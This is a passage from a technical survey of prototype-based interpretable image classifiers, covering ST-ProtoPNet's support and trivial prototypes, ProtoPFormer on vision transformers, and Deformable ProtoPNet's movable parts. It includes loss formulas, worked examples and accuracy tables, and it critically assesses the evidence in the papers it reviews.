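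The analogy with support vector machines is loose. A support vector machine usually takes the features as given and keeps the boundary away from the examples, whereas ST-ProtoPNet also trains the features and moves the prototypes of different classes towards each other. A prototype classifier also doesn't need prototypes close to the boundary to get the boundary right, because the line halfway between two prototypes stays in place if both move directly away from it by the same distance.

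### Two branches and their losses

ST-ProtoPNet has one backbone and two branches. Each branch has its own small extra layers, prototypes and final layer, and training alternates between the branches from one batch of images to the next. For an image of class $y$ with patch vectors $v$, both branches use a cluster term $c$ and a separation term $s$:

$$c=\max_{p\in P_y}\max_{v}\,\mathrm{sim}(v,p),\qquad s=\max_{p\notin P_y}\max_{v}\,\mathrm{sim}(v,p).$$

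Each branch adds one new term, which compares the prototypes of every pair of classes. All prototypes have length 1, so the inner product $p^\top q$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$L_{\text{close}}=\sum_{c_1<c_2}\;\min_{p\in P_{c_1},\,q\in P_{c_2}}p^\top q,\qquad L_{\text{disc}}=\sum_{c_1<c_2}\;\max_{p\in P_{c_1},\,q\in P_{c_2}}p^\top q .$$

The support branch maximises the closeness term $L_{\text{close}}$, which pulls together the two least similar prototypes of each pair of classes. The trivial branch minimises the discrimination term $L_{\text{disc}}$, which pushes the two most similar ones apart. With the weights that Wang and colleagues chose, the full losses are

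$$L_{\text{support}}=L_{\text{id}}-0.8\,c+0.48\,s-L_{\text{close}}+0.001\,L_{\text{orth}},$$

$$L_{\text{trivial}}=L_{\text{id}}-0.8\,c+0.08\,s+L_{\text{disc}}+0.001\,L_{\text{orth}},$$

where $L_{\text{id}}$ is the classification error and $L_{\text{orth}}$ is TesNet's orthogonality loss. The branches therefore also differ in the weight on separation, which is six times as large for the support prototypes.

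To classify an image, the network adds the two branches' scores for each class. For a photograph of a parakeet auklet, the support branch gave the correct species 22.9 points, with strong matches on the beak and belly. The trivial branch added 20.3, with strong matches on the neck and underside, bringing the total to 43.2.

### An example with two albatrosses

Suppose a backbone represents each patch as a direction in a plane. In photographs of the Laysan albatross, belly patches are at 5 degrees and head patches at 35. In photographs of the sooty albatross, head patches are at 55 degrees and belly patches at 85. The boundary between the species is then at 45 degrees, 10 degrees from the head patches and 40 from the belly patches.

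If each species has one prototype, that prototype can sit on the head or on the belly. The table gives the losses for each placement, for an image of either species. It leaves out the classification error. The orthogonality loss is zero because each class has only one prototype.

| Both prototypes on | Cosine between prototypes | Separation term | Support loss | Trivial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
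| Heads | 0.94 | 0.94 | −1.29 | 0.21 |
| Bellies | 0.17 | 0.64 | −0.67 | −0.57 |

The support loss is lower on the heads and the trivial loss is lower on the bellies. With ProtoPNet's initial weights, the classification error is 0.19 lower on the bellies, which isn't enough to move the support prototypes off the heads. The network therefore has to learn features that distinguish the two heads in order to reduce that error. This is why Wang and colleagues expect support prototypes to improve the backbone.

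In Wang and colleagues' supplementary material, one support prototype of the Laysan albatross shows the head, and the closest support prototype from any other species shows the head of a sooty albatross. Some trivial prototypes of both species show the sea, which can help distinguish an albatross from a blackbird but is little help in telling the two albatrosses apart.

With 200 species, the closeness term is less selective than the example suggests. It weights all 19,900 pairs of species equally, so it pulls an albatross's prototypes towards a wren's as well as towards another albatross's. It also conflicts with the orthogonality loss. If each class has five mutually orthogonal, unit-length prototypes, their sum has length $\sqrt5$, so the 25 inner products between two classes add up to at most 5. The average cosine between the two classes' prototypes is therefore at most 0.2.

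Wang and colleagues report an average cosine distance between support prototypes of different species of 0.73 with a VGG-19 backbone and 0.65 with ResNet-34. If these averages cover all pairs of prototypes, the average cosine similarities are 0.27 and 0.35, too high for the prototypes within each class to be exactly orthogonal. This isn't surprising, because the closeness term has a thousand times the weight of the orthogonality loss.

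Projection then undoes much of the closeness between support prototypes. Wang and colleagues also measured the distances between the training features nearest to the prototypes, which are presumably the patches that replace them during projection. With VGG-19, these distances averaged 0.93 for the support branch and 0.92 for the trivial branch, so the finished support prototypes may be no closer together than the trivial ones. With ResNet-34, the support distances were still smaller, at 0.86 against 0.95.

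### Accuracy of each set and of both

The next table gives percentage accuracy on cropped images. The "trivial" and "support" networks each have only that kind of prototype, and "both" is ST-ProtoPNet with five of each kind per class.

| Backbone | CUB, trivial | CUB, support | CUB, both | Cars, trivial | Cars, support | Cars, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
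| VGG-19 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.9 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Support prototypes alone are more accurate than trivial ones on every backbone for CUB, by 0.65 points on average, and on five of six backbones for Stanford Cars, by about 0.3 points. The full network is on average 1.3 points more accurate than TesNet on CUB and 0.5 points more accurate on Stanford Cars. On Stanford Cars, it is still about a point less accurate than the plain ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 classifiers.

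Part of the gain comes from combining models. Chen and colleagues had found that several ProtoPNets together are more accurate than one. Wang and colleagues controlled for this on CUB by training networks with two branches of the same kind. Averaged over the six backbones, a single trivial network scored 82.7 per cent and a single support network 83.3. Two support branches scored 83.6, and the mixed pair 84.2.

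The mixed network gains 1.5 points over a single trivial one. About 0.65 of this comes from switching to support prototypes, 0.25 from adding a second support branch, and 0.6 from making one of the two branches trivial, so more than half of the gain requires two branches. Training the branches together doesn't make either of them better, since the support branch inside ST-ProtoPNet averages 83.25 per cent by itself, about the same as a separate support network. The benefit of having two branches comes only from adding their scores. Models that make different mistakes generally combine well, and the experiment doesn't test branches that differ in some other way, so the gain may not depend on the boundary.

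Another result counts against the support vector argument. On uncropped CUB images with ResNet-50, a network with only the cluster, separation and orthogonality terms reached 86.5 per cent accuracy. Adding the closeness term, which pulls prototypes towards the boundary, raised this to 87.5, but adding the discrimination term, which pushes them away, also raised it, to 87.2. If accuracy suffered because prototypes were too far from the boundary, pushing them further away should have lowered it.

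### Bird or background

Wang and colleagues also tested whether support prototypes fall on the bird more often than trivial ones. For each uncropped CUB test image, they averaged the similarity maps of all of a class's prototypes into one heat map and compared it with a hand-drawn outline of the bird. All the networks used VGG-19. The first column below is the share of the heat map inside the outline. The second is the average activation outside the bird as a percentage of the average inside, so lower is better. The third is the overlap between the bird and the strongly activated area.

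| Network | Share inside (%) | Outside-to-inside ratio (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 48.7 | 37.3 | 38.0 |
| TesNet | 59.4 | 39.0 | 36.9 |
| Trivial only | 63.1 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| Support only | 63.9 | 28.7 | 42.0 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 66.4 | 28.1 | 41.1 |

Support prototypes do better than trivial ones on all three measures, although the share inside the outline rises by less than one point. Trivial prototypes alone achieve most of the improvement over ProtoPNet on that measure. Because the maps are averaged, the table doesn't show how many individual prototypes fall on the background.

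A pruning test in the supplementary material comes closer to counting background prototypes. ProtoPNet's pruning rule removes a prototype if too few of its six nearest training patches belong to its own class, which often happens with patches of sky or water. Wang and colleagues added either the closeness term, which produces support prototypes, or the discrimination term, which produces trivial ones, to ProtoPNet without the orthogonality loss. The rule removed 666 of the original network's 2,000 prototypes, 701 trivial prototypes and 409 support prototypes. Before pruning, the support version was also the most accurate, at 79.7 per cent against 78.2 for the original. This is the clearest evidence for the closeness term because each network has only one branch.

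Neither test measures locality.

### The number of prototypes

*Tell me why* lists ST-ProtoPNet with 86.1 per cent on CUB and 92.7 on Stanford Cars, using 8,000 prototypes in total and 40 per decision, but the accuracies and prototype counts come from different experiments. Both accuracies are for cropped images with ten prototypes per class, or about 2,000 in total. Wang and colleagues used 40 per class, or 8,000 in total, for uncropped bird images, on which the same backbone, DenseNet-161, reached only 82.7 per cent.

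ST-ProtoPNet uses 40 prototypes per class to match the number of vectors in Deformable ProtoPNet, which has ten prototypes per class with four pieces each. On uncropped birds, going from 10 to 40 prototypes per class raised ST-ProtoPNet's accuracy by an average of 2.4 points over seven backbones. With ten per class, it beat TesNet by only 0.2 points on average and lost to it on two backbones. With 40 per class, combining support and trivial prototypes was about 0.4 points more accurate than using support prototypes alone.

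Forty matches per class are far too many for a reader to check, and even ten are a lot. Peng, He and Chen (2025) argue in *ProtoSolo* that such explanations are hard to follow, and propose a network that activates a single prototype per decision. They report accuracy on a par with the best interpretable methods on CUB and Stanford Cars. However, each of their prototypes is a whole feature map, so it carries more information than one of ST-ProtoPNet's vectors.

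The equal split between support and trivial prototypes may also be wasteful. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) suggests that data with very uneven class sizes may need a flexible number of each.

### Whether closeness helps a reader

Support prototypes could in principle provide better explanations, because someone who confuses two albatrosses needs to know where they differ. But the usual explanation shows only matches with the predicted species. If a Laysan albatross's head prototype looks much like a sooty albatross's head, the match alone won't convince anyone that the bird is a Laysan. The network would have to show both heads side by side and mark the difference.

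Support prototypes may also cover fewer parts. On Stanford Cars they mostly show lights and front bumpers, while the trivial ones also show wheels, doors and windows. Wang and colleagues ran no user study because they consider the results of such studies subjective and hard to reproduce. There is therefore no direct evidence that readers benefit.

The consistency score provides some indirect evidence, but it doesn't favour closeness in particular. *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author, reports a consistency of 74.1 per cent for ST-ProtoPNet on uncropped CUB with VGG-19, against 60.8 for TesNet and 45.3 for ProtoPNet. The paper's own network, MGProto, places its prototypes at the centres of feature clusters and scored 93.2. It was also more accurate with ResNet-34 and ten prototypes per class,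 at 82.2 per cent against 77.4, and had less activation outside the bird. Without its two extra training losses, MGProto still had a consistency of 93.0 and an accuracy of 79.6. So prototypes don't have to lie near the boundary to be accurate, coherent or on the bird.

### No test on transformers

Nobody appears to have tested support prototypes on a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues used seven backbones, all convolutional. *ProtoMask* (2025) lists three prototype networks built on transformers (ProtoPFormer, ProtoViT and ViT-Net) and groups ST-ProtoPNet with the descendants of ProtoPNet. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProtoViT, which has cluster, separation and orthogonality losses but no closeness term. Ma and colleagues cite ST-ProtoPNet but leave it out of their accuracy comparison.

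The closeness term depends only on the prototype vectors, so it doesn't require convolution and could be added to a network that scores patch tokens. It is less clearly suited to a frozen backbone, because Wang and colleagues expect the benefit to come from features that adapt to tell similar parts apart. With frozen DINOv2 features, only the small layers after the backbone could adapt.

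## What happens when a vision transformer replaces the convolutional network

ProtoPNet's scoring layer needs only a grid of feature vectors, which a vision transformer can also provide. The simplest way to replace the convolutional network is therefore to discard the class token, arrange the patch tokens in a grid, and compare each one with the prototypes as before. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried this with three transformers in *ProtoPFormer*. On CUB, the resulting classifiers were about as accurate as the plain transformers, but their prototypes often matched the background or spots scattered across the image. Xue and colleagues designed a new network, also called ProtoPFormer, to correct this.

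### The direct transplant

The smallest of the three backbones, DeiT-Tiny, has 5.6 million parameters and is pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. It produces a 14 by 14 grid of patch tokens, and an added layer converts each token into a vector of 192 numbers. Each class has ten prototypes, and the final layer keeps ProtoPNet's starting weights. The backbone trains along with the prototypes.

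Xue and colleagues also removed the cluster cost, the separation cost and projection, because ProtoPNet with a vision transformer backbone was more accurate without them. The network they tested therefore kept ProtoPNet's scoring rule but was trained only on the classification error, which doesn't require a prototype to lie close to any patch.

With DeiT-Tiny, this version of ProtoPNet classified 81.36 per cent of the CUB test images correctly, compared with 80.57 per cent for the plain transformer. Since accuracy was no lower, any fault must be in the similarity maps.

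### Prototypes on the background

Xue and colleagues call the fault "distraction", meaning that high similarities appear on the background and those on the bird are fragmented. In a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, for example, the two strongest ProtoPNet prototypes both respond strongly to the background. Two other prototype networks on the same backbone learned to use grass as evidence for two breeds of dog, presumably because dogs often appear on grass.

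The missing cluster cost does not seem to explain the problem. In *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2024) kept both the cluster and separation costs on a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, and their heat maps show the same problem. So do the maps that Zhu and colleagues made with DINOv2.

Convolutional backbones also produce background prototypes. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows the ten American goldfinch prototypes of a ProtoPNet on DenseNet-161, and five of them are on the background. Some background activation may be useful. When Lin and Wright penalised prototypes for activating outside the bird, accuracy was highest if the penalty allowed 20 to 25 per cent of the activation there, and a limit below 10 per cent reduced it. The transformer therefore seems to worsen an existing weakness, though none of these papers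 counts background prototypes on both kinds of backbone under the same conditions.

### How self-attention could cause it

Xue and colleagues blame self-attention. If the rows of $X$ are the tokens, a self-attention layer with $H$ heads computes

$$\mathrm{MHSA}(X)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h\,X\,W_h ,$$

where each row of $A_h$ holds the weights with which one token draws on all the others, and $W_h$ is a learned matrix. If the row for a patch of sky gives a weight of 0.4 to a patch of the bird's head, then 40 per cent of that head's output for the sky comes from the bird. After a dozen such layers, a sky token may carry enough information about the bird to identify the species.

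That would explain why the network stays accurate. A prototype's score is its maximum over all positions, so the network needs only one token that reveals the class, and the classification error is the same whether that token is on the bird or beside it.

In the version published at the IJCAI conference in 2024, Xue and colleagues added a measurement of the average similarity between all pairs of positions in an image. It was much higher in the transformer than in a convolutional network. If the tokens are nearly alike, a prototype that matches one of them will match many others, and the map will be scattered.

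*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) provides independent evidence. It measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside the object's bounding box. For a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, this was 42.7 per cent of images. For the convolutional network ResNet, with the average of all positions in place of the class token, it was 68.4 per cent. Pretraining without labels, using DINO, made little difference, with 45.3 per cent for a transformer and 71.1 per cent for a ResNet.

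Shi and colleagues then hid patches of the input. Hiding the half that most resembled the class token barely changed accuracy, while hiding the least similar patches reduced it sharply. The background pixels contributed little, even though the background tokens resembled the class token. They conclude that information about the object had spread into the background tokens. They attribute this to image-level labels that don't mark where the object is, photographs that mostly contain more background than object, and global attention, which lets the network store evidence anywhere.

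They also restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer. The share of images whose best patch lay on the object rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. This is the best evidence that attention causes the spreading, because they changed the attention range itself. It also suggests that the mixing raises accuracy by several points. However, none of these tests used prototypes.

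How much a patch token mixes with other tokens seems to depend on training. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that the last layer blends the tokens until they all hold roughly the same information. The classifier still got 75.75 per cent of validation images right, averaged over patches, when it used a single patch token in place of the class token. But *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that patch tokens stay tied to their own place in the image if the transformer is trained with a class token, and less so if it is trained on the average of all tokens.

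Xue and colleagues cite this second finding as the reason for using the two kinds of token separately. The finding seems to conflict with their account of the fault, in which every patch token is full of global information. Both could be true if the direct transplant causes part of the fault. It discards the class token and trains the patch tokens to identify the species by themselves, which rewards collecting information from the whole image.

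### ProtoPFormer's two branches

ProtoPFormer keeps the class token and gives it prototypes of its own. The global branch compares the class token with ten global prototypes per bird species. The local branch compares the patch tokens with ten local prototypes per species and takes the maximum over positions, as ProtoPNet does. Each branch has a final layer with fixed weights and produces a score for every class. The network's output is a weighted sum of the two:

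$$z=\lambda_g z_g+\lambda_l z_l .$$

The class token also decides which patches the local branch may use. For this, Xue and colleagues use attention rollout, a method that estimates how much each patch has contributed to the class token through all the layers so far. It multiplies the attention matrices together, layer by layer:

$$\tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)},\qquad A^{(l)}=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h^{(l)},\qquad \tilde A^{(0)}=I .$$

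The identity matrix $I$ is included because each layer adds its output to the token it received. If the class token gives a weight of 0.5 to a wing token, and the wing token gave 0.3 to a sky patch in the previous layer, that path adds 0.15 to that patch's influence on the class token. The class token's row of $\tilde A$ then holds one influence value per patch.

ProtoPFormer reads off this row at the second-to-last layer and keeps the patches with the highest values: 81 of 196 for CUB and 121 for Stanford Cars, where the object fills more of the picture. With $\gamma_j=1$ for a kept patch and 0 for a discarded one, and $\Psi_{ij}$ for the raw match between tokens $i$ and $j$, the last layer uses the attention weights

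$$A_{ij}=\frac{\gamma_j\,e^{\Psi_{ij}}}{\sum_k\gamma_k\,e^{\Psi_{ik}}} .$$

Discarded patches can no longer pass anything on in that layer, and the local prototypes don't score them.

The mask relies on the assumption that the patches with the most influence on the class token show the object. They mostly do in Xue and colleagues' examples. Shi and colleagues' results raise some doubt, because they found that the class token of a label-trained transformer tends to be more similar to the background than to the object. However, they measured similarity, not influence by rollout.

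### The spread penalty

The mask still leaves 81 patches over which a local prototype can scatter. ProtoPFormer therefore treats each similarity map as a cloud of points and fits a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill with a centre $\hat\mu$ and a spread $\hat\Sigma$. For similarities $s_i$ at grid positions $x_i$,

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i},\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i\,(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top}{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i-1} .$$

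Two penalties act on these values. The first pushes apart the centres of the $m$ local prototypes of a class, and the second shrinks the spread of each map:

$$L_\mu=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(t_\mu-\lVert\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j\rVert^2,\,0\big),\qquad L_\sigma=\mathrm{tr}\big(\max(0,\hat\Sigma-t_\sigma)\big).$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, which here are the horizontal and vertical variances. Xue and colleagues set the thresholds to $t_\mu=2$ and $t_\sigma=1$ and train with the loss $L_{\text{id}}+0.5\,L_\mu+0.1\,L_\sigma$, where $L_{\text{id}}$ is again the classification error.

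Suppose a prototype matches three patches in one row of the grid, with similarities of 2, 5 and 2, and has zero similarity to the rest. The similarities add up to 9, so the denominator of the variance is 9 − 1 = 8. The vertical variance is zero because the three patches are in the same row. The table compares three adjacent patches with three distant ones.

| Map | Columns of the matches | Centre | Horizontal variance | Spread penalty |
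|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | (2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Scattered | 2, 7, 12 | 7 | (2 × 25 + 2 × 25) / 8 = 12.5 | 11.5 |

With its weight of 0.1, the penalty adds 1.15 to the loss for the scattered map and nothing for the compact one. But the penalty acts on parts of the map that the classifier does not use. Both maps have the same maximum, 5 in column 7, so the prototype contributes the same amount to the class scores in both cases.

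The centres don't have to be far apart to avoid the penalty. If positions are measured in patches, the penalty is zero for two centres at least $\sqrt2$ patches apart, or about 23 pixels. Ten prototypes could all meet this condition within a block of four by five patches (64 by 80 pixels). That block is roughly the size of the box in the consistency score, and a bird's head can fill it.

### Accuracy of the transplanted methods

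Xue and colleagues ran six earlier interpretable methods on uncropped images with the same three backbones and averaged each result over six runs. ProtoTree and ViT-NeT arrange their prototypes in decision trees. ConceptTransformer needs human-labelled attributes, which Stanford Cars lacks. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Method | CUB, DeiT-Tiny | CUB, DeiT-Small | CUB, CaiT-XXS | Cars, DeiT-Tiny | Cars, DeiT-Small | Cars, CaiT-XXS |
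|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 80.57 | 84.28 | 83.95 | 86.21 | 90.06 | 90.19 |
| ProtoPNet | 81.36 | 84.04 | 84.02 | 86.84 | 88.21 | 88.87 |
| TesNet | 77.72 | 81.36 | 81.52 | 84.69 | 87.31 | 88.12 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 75.79 | 79.53 | 81.09 | 82.01 | 87.42 | 87.51 |
| ProtoTree | 68.50 | 70.57 | 72.33 | 70.02 | 74.95 | 73.15 |
| ConceptTransformer | 74.71 | 79.74 | 78.81 | – | – | – |
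| ViT-NeT | 81.98 | 84.26 | 84.51 | 88.41 | 91.34 | 91.54 |
| ProtoPFormer | 82.26 | 84.85 | 84.79 | 88.48 | 90.86 | 91.04 |

ProtoPFormer is more accurate than the plain transformer in every column, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. It also leads on a third dataset, of dog breeds, but ViT-NeT beats it on Stanford Cars with the two larger backbones.

ProtoPNet's results on birds don't support Xue and colleagues' claim that it and its variants do markedly worse on a vision transformer than on a convolutional network. On the larger backbones, the transplanted ProtoPNet is within a quarter of a point of the plain transformer, and on the smallest it does better. Its 81.36 per cent on uncropped bird images is also higher than any ProtoPNet result on cropped images in Wang and colleagues' TesNet paper. It falls one to two points below the plain transformer only on cars and dogs, with the larger backbones.

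TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet lose several points of accuracy on birds. But Xue and colleagues had removed TesNet's cluster and separation losses and its projection, and replaced a layer of Deformable ProtoPNet. They made these changes to raise accuracy. The ranking of the methods also may not carry over to other transformers. When Zhu and colleagues used the official code on DINO and DINOv2 backbones, TesNet was more accurate than ProtoPNet in all six comparisons.

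Li and colleagues got much worse results when they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. On ViT-B/16, prototypes that use ProtoPNet's distance failed to learn at all, and prototypes that use cosine similarity reached 69.2 per cent accuracy on CUB, compared with 78.5 for the plain transformer. They suspect that attention produces features in which direction matters more than distance. That can't fully explain the failure, because Xue and colleagues' ProtoPNet uses the same distance and works. Li and colleagues' distance-based prototypes also reached only 33.6 per cent on the convolutional DenseNet-121, where ProtoPNet had reached 79 in earlier work, so their training recipe probably didn't suit such prototypes on any backbone.

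### Whether compact maps cure the fault

ProtoPFormer's heat maps look much better. In the examples, the strongest prototypes highlight a bird's head or underside, a dog's head or belly, and a car's window or wheel. According to the captions, Xue and colleagues chose the images at random, but a few dozen pictures are limited evidence. The main paper reports no consistency score, although Huang and Xue had helped devise that metric. The compactness of the heat maps isn't an independent finding either, because the model is trained directly to produce it.

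The mask could even hide the network's reliance on the background. Suppose an albatross prototype responds to the sea, and attention has copied some information about the sea into the token for the bird's head. The sea token matches the prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and the head token with 0.3. Without a mask, the map peaks on the sea, so a reader can see the problem. With the mask, the sea token drops out and the map peaks on the head, even though the score still comes from information about the sea. ProtoPFormer's design doesn't rule this out, because it applies the mask only in the last layer. In DeiT, which has 12 layers, the tokens have by then gone through 11 rounds of unrestricted mixing.

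The spread penalty has a similar loophole. A transformer adds a position embedding to every input patch, so the network can learn tokens that differ by location and prototypes that each respond to one location. The activation map of such a prototype would be compact regardless of what evidence the tokens carried.

The IJCAI version reports that ProtoPFormer's patch tokens are much less alike than those of ProtoPNet on the same transformer, so a prototype no longer matches every patch at once. This is some evidence that the training changes the features themselves as well as the picture. But tokens can differ and still contain information from distant parts of the image. Neither version of the paper measures locality, which would show whether they do.

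The ablations don't settle the question because they report only accuracy, which barely changes. Keeping 64 or 144 patches instead of 81 changes DeiT-Tiny's accuracy on CUB by less than 0.4 points. Raising the spread threshold from 1 to 8 nearly switches the penalty off, since even a completely flat map over a nine-by-nine block of patches has a variance of only about 6.7 in each direction. Accuracy went from 82.26 to 82.19 per cent with DeiT-Tiny and from 84.85 to 84.97 with DeiT-Small. The penalty therefore has little effect on accuracy and doesn't explain ProtoPFormer's higher accuracy. When Shi and colleagues restricted the mixing itself, accuracy fell by more than eight points. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the suspicion that the penalty makes the map more compact without changing the mixing.

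Xue and colleagues never remove the mask completely in their ablations. Zhu and colleagues' consistency score fell by more than half when they did not discard the background, a hint that this step matters for coherence, at least in their method.

The IJCAI version also includes a 186-participant study modelled on HIVE, a protocol for testing visual explanations on people. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The table gives the results in per cent for CUB with DeiT-Tiny.

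| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | TesNet | ViT-NeT | ProtoPFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 33.54 | 51.67 | 50.83 | 23.13 | 66.88 |
| Incorrect predictions | 63.78 | 47.07 | 46.37 | 75.49 | 34.98 |

Xue and colleagues emphasise the first row, where ProtoPFormer scores twice as high as ProtoPNet, but they don't define the second. In HIVE, the corresponding figure is the share of wrong predictions that participants recognise as wrong. If that holds here, people accepted 67 per cent of ProtoPFormer's correct predictions and 65 per cent of its incorrect ones. For ProtoPNet, the figures would be 34 and 36 per cent. ProtoPFormer's explanations would then be more convincing but wouldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If the second row instead counts wrong predictions that people accepted, ViT-NeT's users trusted its errors three times as often as its correct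 answers, which is hard to believe.

In a second task, participants saw the maps of all five methods and were asked to choose the correct explanation for an image. They chose ProtoPFormer's map 56.67 per cent of the time and that of the runner-up, ViT-NeT, 10 per cent. Participants clearly preferred compact maps on the bird, but they had only the maps to go by, so their choices can't show whether the model's score depends on the highlighted part.

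### The global branch and reasoning by parts

ProtoPFormer's score comes partly from matches with object parts and partly from the class token, which doesn't represent any particular place in the image. Xue and colleagues trace the scores for a photograph of an indigo bunting. The local prototypes match the bird's indigo head and belly and its black feet. The indigo bunting class receives 32.24 points in total, and the runner-up, the boat-tailed grackle, receives 24.36. More than 40 per cent of the bunting's points come from the global branch, which uses the class token.

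Xue and colleagues say that in this case the global branch scored the grackle slightly above the bunting and the local branch corrected it. However, the branch scores in their figure add up to the printed totals only if the global branch also scored the bunting higher.

Partial explanations of this kind are common. *Tell me why* notes that the prototypes on a typical score sheet often account for less than half of the prediction, and proposes printing that share beside them. One could do the same for ProtoPFormer by printing the local branch's share.

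The global prototypes seem to capture pose and overall appearance. In the examples, two global prototypes for the Gordon setter respond to front and side views of the dog. Ma and colleagues object that a picture of a vector trained to match the class token has no semantic connection to the input image. They also criticise ProtoPFormer for omitting projection, so even its local prototypes have no training patch to represent them.

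Accuracy depends heavily on the global prototypes. Reducing them from ten per class to three lowers DeiT-Tiny's accuracy on CUB from 82.26 to 80.31 per cent, which is less than the direct transplant achieves with no global branch. Halving the number of local prototypes lowers accuracy by only half a point. A bar chart in the paper shows that the two branches together are more accurate than either alone, so the local prototypes also contribute.

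The two branches can also disagree. For a photograph of a scissor-tailed flycatcher, the local branch predicted a *Sayornis*, a different kind of flycatcher, and the global branch corrected the error. Xue and colleagues count this as a success for joint decisions. The final prediction was correct, but the part matches support the *Sayornis*, so they can't explain that prediction.

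## Prototypes made of movable parts

ProtoPFormer penalises scattered similarity maps, but each of its local prototypes is still a single vector. Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoViT build each prototype from several vectors, called sub-prototypes, which can match different positions in different images. This lets one prototype cover a larger part of a bird, such as the whole head, without requiring that part to have a fixed shape.

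### When the bird turns round

In ProtoPNet's general form, a prototype can be a small block of vectors that the network slides across the grid as a unit. Suppose a block has a head vector on the left and a breast vector on the right, and the network adds their similarities. In a photograph of a bird facing left, the head matches at 0.9 and the breast at 0.8, for a total of 1.7. If the same bird faces right, both parts are still visible, but the head is now to the right of the breast, so the block cannot match both. Its best position may put the head vector on the head (0.9) and the breast vector on the leaves beyond it (0.1), for a total of 1.0.

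A class could keep a separate prototype for each pose, but it would then have fewer for other parts. ProtoPNet's prototypes usually cover one grid cell, so they have no arrangement of cells to match. A cell of a 7 by 7 grid is large enough to contain several features, but a token in a transformer's 14 by 14 grid covers only a quarter of that area. A prototype of the same size therefore needs four tokens, and their arrangement may not match the image.

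### Offsets predicted from the image

Donnelly, Barnett and Chen describe the first prototype network with movable parts in *Deformable ProtoPNet*. A prototype has either four sub-prototypes, which start at the corners of a square, or nine, which start as a three-by-three block. The network places the prototype's centre at each position of a 14 by 14 grid in turn. Two small convolutional layers look at the image features around that position and predict a horizontal and a vertical shift for each sub-prototype. With $p_k$ for sub-prototype $k$, $u_k$ for its starting place relative to the centre $c$, and $\Delta_k(c)$ for its shift, the similarity at $c$ is

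$$g(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{\rho}p_k^\top z\big(c+u_k+\Delta_k(c)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the number of sub-prototypes and $z(\cdot)$ is the feature vector at the shifted position. The prototype's score is the largest $g(c)$ over all centres.

The network rescales every sub-prototype and every feature vector to length $1/\sqrt\rho$. The whole prototype, with its sub-prototypes stacked into one vector, then has length 1, and $g(c)$ is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the stacked features. For a photograph of an eastern towhee, the best prototype of that species scored 0.960 out of a possible 1.

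The shifts depend on the image and the centre, but not on the prototype. All 2,000 prototypes of a network for 200 species therefore share the same four shifts at a given centre. The shifts can adapt to a bird that faces right, but they can't move one prototype's pieces to the beak and another's to the crown from the same centre. Donnelly and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Interpolation between grid positions

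A predicted shift is usually a fraction of a cell, so the network needs a feature vector for a point between cells. The standard method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding vectors. But an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 rather than 1. The score would then drop between cells even if the direction matched well.

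Donnelly and colleagues avoid this by averaging the squares of the numbers and then taking square roots. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1,

$$z=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,z_i^2},$$

where the square and the root apply to each number in the vector separately. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), this gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.

The formula takes square roots, which are never negative, so it removes every minus sign even when the shift is zero. For example, the vector (0.6, −0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the cosine between the two is −0.28. This doesn't affect convolutional features that have passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Vision transformer patch tokens normally contain negative numbers, so the formula would distort them unless an added layer made them non-negative first.

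### The margin and orthogonality terms

Training uses a cluster loss and a separation loss, as in ProtoPNet, and adds a margin that makes classification harder. For each training image, the network subtracts 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from the angle between the image features and every prototype of a wrong class. A wrong prototype at an angle of 1 radian has a cosine of 0.54, but the loss is computed with 0.62, so the network has to push that prototype further away to get the same loss.

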